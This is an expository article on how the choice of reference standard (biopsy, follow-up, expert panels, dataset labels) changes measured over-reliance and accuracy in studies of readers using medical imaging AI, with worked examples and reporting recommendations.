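Researchers can score a radiologist as over-reliant only if they know that the AI was wrong. Hospital records rarely show whether it was, and in an experiment the answer depends on the reference standard. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray as normal, sees that the AI has flagged a nodule, and accepts the flag. If the reference standard is an expert panel that finds no nodule on the X-ray, the radiologist has over-relied on the AI, but the same decision counts as correct if the standard is a CT scan that finds a tumour in the same place shortly afterwards.

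### Biopsy and follow-up

A biopsy is strong evidence, but doctors usually order one only when somebody already suspects cancer. Measuring an AI tool's accuracy only in patients who had the confirming test can therefore distort the results, a problem called verification bias. Suppose a tool flags 80 of 100 patients with a disease and 90 of 900 without it, for a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. Doctors then test everyone it flagged but only a tenth of the others. Among the tested patients, the tool flagged 80 of 82 with the disease and 90 of 171 without it, so its sensitivity appears to be 98 percent and its specificity 47 percent. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a 2023 review, describes the same pattern of overestimated sensitivity and underestimated specificity when researchers leave out untested patients.

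The bias can be hard to avoid. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) describes a study of an older scan for lung clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether a clot was found later. In research on AI for thyroid nodules, tissue results generally exist only for nodules that surgeons removed, according to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* (2026). The nodules that doctors only watched, most of them probably benign, are left out.

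Some reliance errors also go unrecorded. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses an AI mark on a cancer and the woman has no biopsy, researchers who count her as healthy will record the mark as a false alarm and the dismissal as correct. If the AI misses a cancer and the radiologist agrees, they will record both as correct.

Longer follow-up corrects some of these mistakes. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, compared the original readings of Swedish screening mammograms with three AI systems. At 93 percent specificity, the radiologists' sensitivity depended on how soon after screening a cancer had to be diagnosed to count.

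| Follow-up | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

The radiologists look nearly perfect with 12 months of follow-up, probably because they had flagged most of the cancers diagnosed that soon. The AI systems matched them at 36 months but did worse with shorter follow-up. Long follow-up also has a drawback, because a cancer diagnosed after four years may not have been visible on the original mammogram, or even present at the time.

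*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, found that seven of 13 studies checked women with negative screening results against a cancer registry. The other six had no follow-up and counted only cancers found at screening.

### Expert panels and inherited labels

A panel of experts can judge every patient, including those whom nobody would biopsy, and the FDA often accepts panels when it evaluates AI devices. Averaging several opinions reduces the effect of one expert's mistake but not the effect of a mistake they all make. The experts usually look at the same image as the AI and the reader, so they can overlook the same disease.

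*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review, covers AI tools that detect inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of 44 studies, the standard for judging the AI was a human reading of the same image. The share of disease that such readings miss varies widely. In one study of human jaws, readers of a single film X-ray detected 16 percent of the disease that microscopy confirmed, while in a study of dogs, the figure for ordinary dental X-rays was 77 percent. If an AI correctly flagged a diseased root that the human readers had missed, the flag would count as an error, and a dentist who accepted it would count as over-reliant.

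Some researchers combine the two methods. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025), tissue results had to confirm each cancer, but the agreement of two radiologists was enough to classify a breast as benign. The radiologists could consult biopsies from the 12 months after each mammogram, but these would not reveal a cancer diagnosed later.

The easiest standard to obtain is the set of labels that comes with a public dataset. Researchers who reuse these labels may not know how the original readers handled borderline images. They may also have trained the AI on labels from the same source. If those labels systematically omit early disease, the AI can learn to miss it too, and the study will count readers as correct when they accept those misses.

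### The same decisions under different standards

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored one set of decisions in several ways. In their crossover study, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, 28 days apart. The AI, a small neural network called ResNet-18, was wrong on 15 of the 50 according to the labels in the public dataset that supplied the X-rays. The researchers had fixed this error rate in advance. In the AI session, students gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

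Knee osteoarthritis is graded from 0 to 4, where 0 is healthy, 1 is doubtful and 2 or more is disease. Half of the 50 X-rays had a label of 0 in the dataset, and the other half had a label of 2 or above. One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels, and gave 23 of them a grade of 1.

Baltay and colleagues use the older, broader definition of over-reliance, which counts every acceptance of a wrong AI result. They report the first three percentages in the fourth column. The rest of that column and the last column are calculated from their counts.

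| Standard | Images | AI wrong on | Over-reliance, as a share of all readings | Share of wrong AI results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels | 50 | 15 | 15.6% | 52% |
| Dataset labels, without the doubtful images | 27 | 7 | 11.4% | 44% |
| New readers, without the doubtful images | 27 | 6 | 7.8% | 35% |
| New readers, doubtful counted as healthy | 50 | 15 | 13.9% | 46% |
| New readers, doubtful counted as diseased | 50 | 20 | 20.9% | 52% |

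The fall from 15.6 to 11.4 percent comes entirely from removing the doubtful images, on which students had accepted wrong AI results especially often. The fall from 11.4 to 7.8 percent comes from five X-rays that were labelled healthy in the dataset but that the new readers judged diseased. The AI had called three of them diseased, so the 101 readings in which students agreed with it changed from over-reliance to correct answers. It had called the other two healthy, so the 51 readings in which students agreed with it changed from correct answers to over-reliance.

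In the third row, every remaining case of over-reliance was missed disease. The AI had raised no false alarms on the six clearly healthy knees, so readers had none to accept, and this row is not evidence that they accept an AI's misses more readily than its false alarms. If the doubtful images count as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases of over-reliance are accepted false alarms, whereas all 533 cases are missed disease if those images count as diseased.

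The new standard isn't necessarily better than the old one. The three readers agreed only slightly before they discussed the images (a kappa of 0.18 on the full scale), and their grades were higher overall than those in the dataset. The results show how much the score can change between two standards that both came from experts.

Students changed a right first answer to a wrong one in 59 of 2,550 readings (2.3 percent) by the dataset labels, and in 40 of 1,377 (2.9 percent) by the new standard. So most of the 15.6 percent consists of errors that students had already made alone, and over-reliance in this narrower sense did not fall when the standard changed.

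The AI's apparent benefit also shrank. When scored against the dataset labels, students' accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.3 percent with the AI (*p* = 0.002). Under the new standard, it rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent on the 27 clear images, and the increase was not significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.178). Most of the original gain came from the doubtful images, where the AI had moved students toward the dataset's labels.

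The link with personality also depended on the standard. More extraverted students were less accurate when judged by the dataset labels, but under the new standard the association changed sign and was no longer significant. Small studies of why readers differ could easily report a trait that is linked to accuracy under only one standard.

### Other standards for the chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested several alternatives to their main standard, including a lower cut-off for the expert panel and the average opinion of the other participants. The table shows effects in percentage points. A positive effect means radiologists came closer to the standard when they had the AI or the clinical history as well as the X-ray. The standard errors are 0.3 or 0.4.

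| Standard | Effect of AI | Effect of clinical history | Radiologists less accurate than CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel average above 50% (main analysis) | −0.3 | +0.9 | 78% |
| Panel average above 30% | +0.1 | +1.1 | 78% |
| Only cases where the panel was clear | −0.7 | +0.4 | 61% |
| Panel average, not rounded to yes or no | +0.6 | +0.7 | Not given |
| Other participants, who had the history | −0.8 | +1.4 | 43% |
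| Other participants, who had only the X-ray | −1.9 | −0.3 | 48% |

The finding that the AI brought no useful average gain largely survives, and so does the pattern of gains and losses behind it.

CheXpert does better than most radiologists when the panel's answers are the standard, but worse than more than half of them when other participants' answers are used instead. The two standards agree in about 89 percent of cases, and the other 11 percent are enough to change the ranking. This matters for judging reliance, because a radiologist has less reason to defer to a tool that is worse than most colleagues.

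The last two rows also suggest that panels can make a correct reading look like an error when the reader used information the panel lacked. The clinical history helped most when the people who set the standard had read it, and not at all when they hadn't. None of them had seen CheXpert's predictions, so the same problem could apply there.

On the broadest question, whether an X-ray is abnormal, the panel and the participants seem to have used different definitions. The panel judged 19.4 percent of the X-rays abnormal, while 50.6 percent were abnormal by the participants' average assessment. Yu and colleagues found the widest differences between radiologists on this question, and those differences could be quite different under another standard. Agarwal and colleagues re-estimated the weights *b* and *d* for other findings and with other statistical methods, but apparently not with another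 standard.

### The share of wrong results in the test

Even with a perfect standard, measured over-reliance depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a reader working alone is right in 80 percent of yes/no cases, regardless of whether the AI is right. When the reader and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is correct. The table covers 100 cases.

| AI wrong in | Disagreements where the AI is right | Disagreements where the reader is right | Score if the reader always follows the AI |
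|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 19 | 4 | 95 |
| 20 cases | 16 | 16 | 80 |
| 50 cases | 10 | 40 | 50 |

A reader who always sides with the AI over-relies on it in 4 cases in the first test and 40 in the last. In the first test, siding with the AI still makes sense for a reader who can't tell when it is right in a disagreement, because it raises the score from 80 to 95. In the last test, that reader would do better to ignore the AI.

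Readers seldom know the error rate in advance, but even without feedback they can notice whether the AI contradicts them in 23 cases or in 50 and adjust how much they trust it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when the tool is generally reliable and they are busy and near the end of a shift.

The kind of AI error matters as well as the number of errors. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 lay people classified invented patients as having a cold, flu or dengue. They became better at judging when to rely on an AI trained on balanced data, but an AI trained on too many dengue cases disrupted this learning.

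The AI was wrong in 13 percent of cases in the chest X-ray study by Bernstein and colleagues and in 47 percent in the UK screening study. Neither experiment compared different error rates, so it is unclear how much the error rate contributed to the difference in their results.

### What a study has to report

In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, readers who answered before seeing the AI's answer changed a right answer to match the AI in 33.9 percent of the cases where it was wrong. The students did so in at most 8 percent of such cases (59 of 765), so the readers' rate was more than four times as high. The students' figure of 15.6 percent was calculated on a different basis, and comparing it with the 33.9 percent makes the readers' rate look only about twice as high.

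Baltay and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they built the standard, how well the experts agreed, how they handled ambiguous cases, and which kinds of error occurred. To compare one over-reliance figure with another, a reader of both studies would need somewhat more:

- **The source of the correct answers.** This includes what information the experts had, how long any follow-up lasted, and what share of patients had a definitive test.
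- **Disagreement and doubt.** The study should give the experts' agreement before discussion, the number of borderline cases, and the results with those cases counted each way.
- **The AI's errors.** Readers of the study need the tool's version and cut-off, the number of wrong results, and whether the researchers invented them, selected them or took them as they came.
- **What participants knew.** They may have been told the AI's accuracy, seen a run of correct results first, or received feedback during the test.
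- **Answers without the AI.** Each participant should give one for every case.
- **Counts as well as percentages.** The most useful are the number of readings where the AI was wrong and the participant's own answer was right, and how many of those answers changed.
- **Missed disease and false alarms separately.** A combined figure depends on how many of each the test happened to contain.
- **Under-reliance on the same cases.** Without it, a participant who rejects everything the AI suggests would look ideal.
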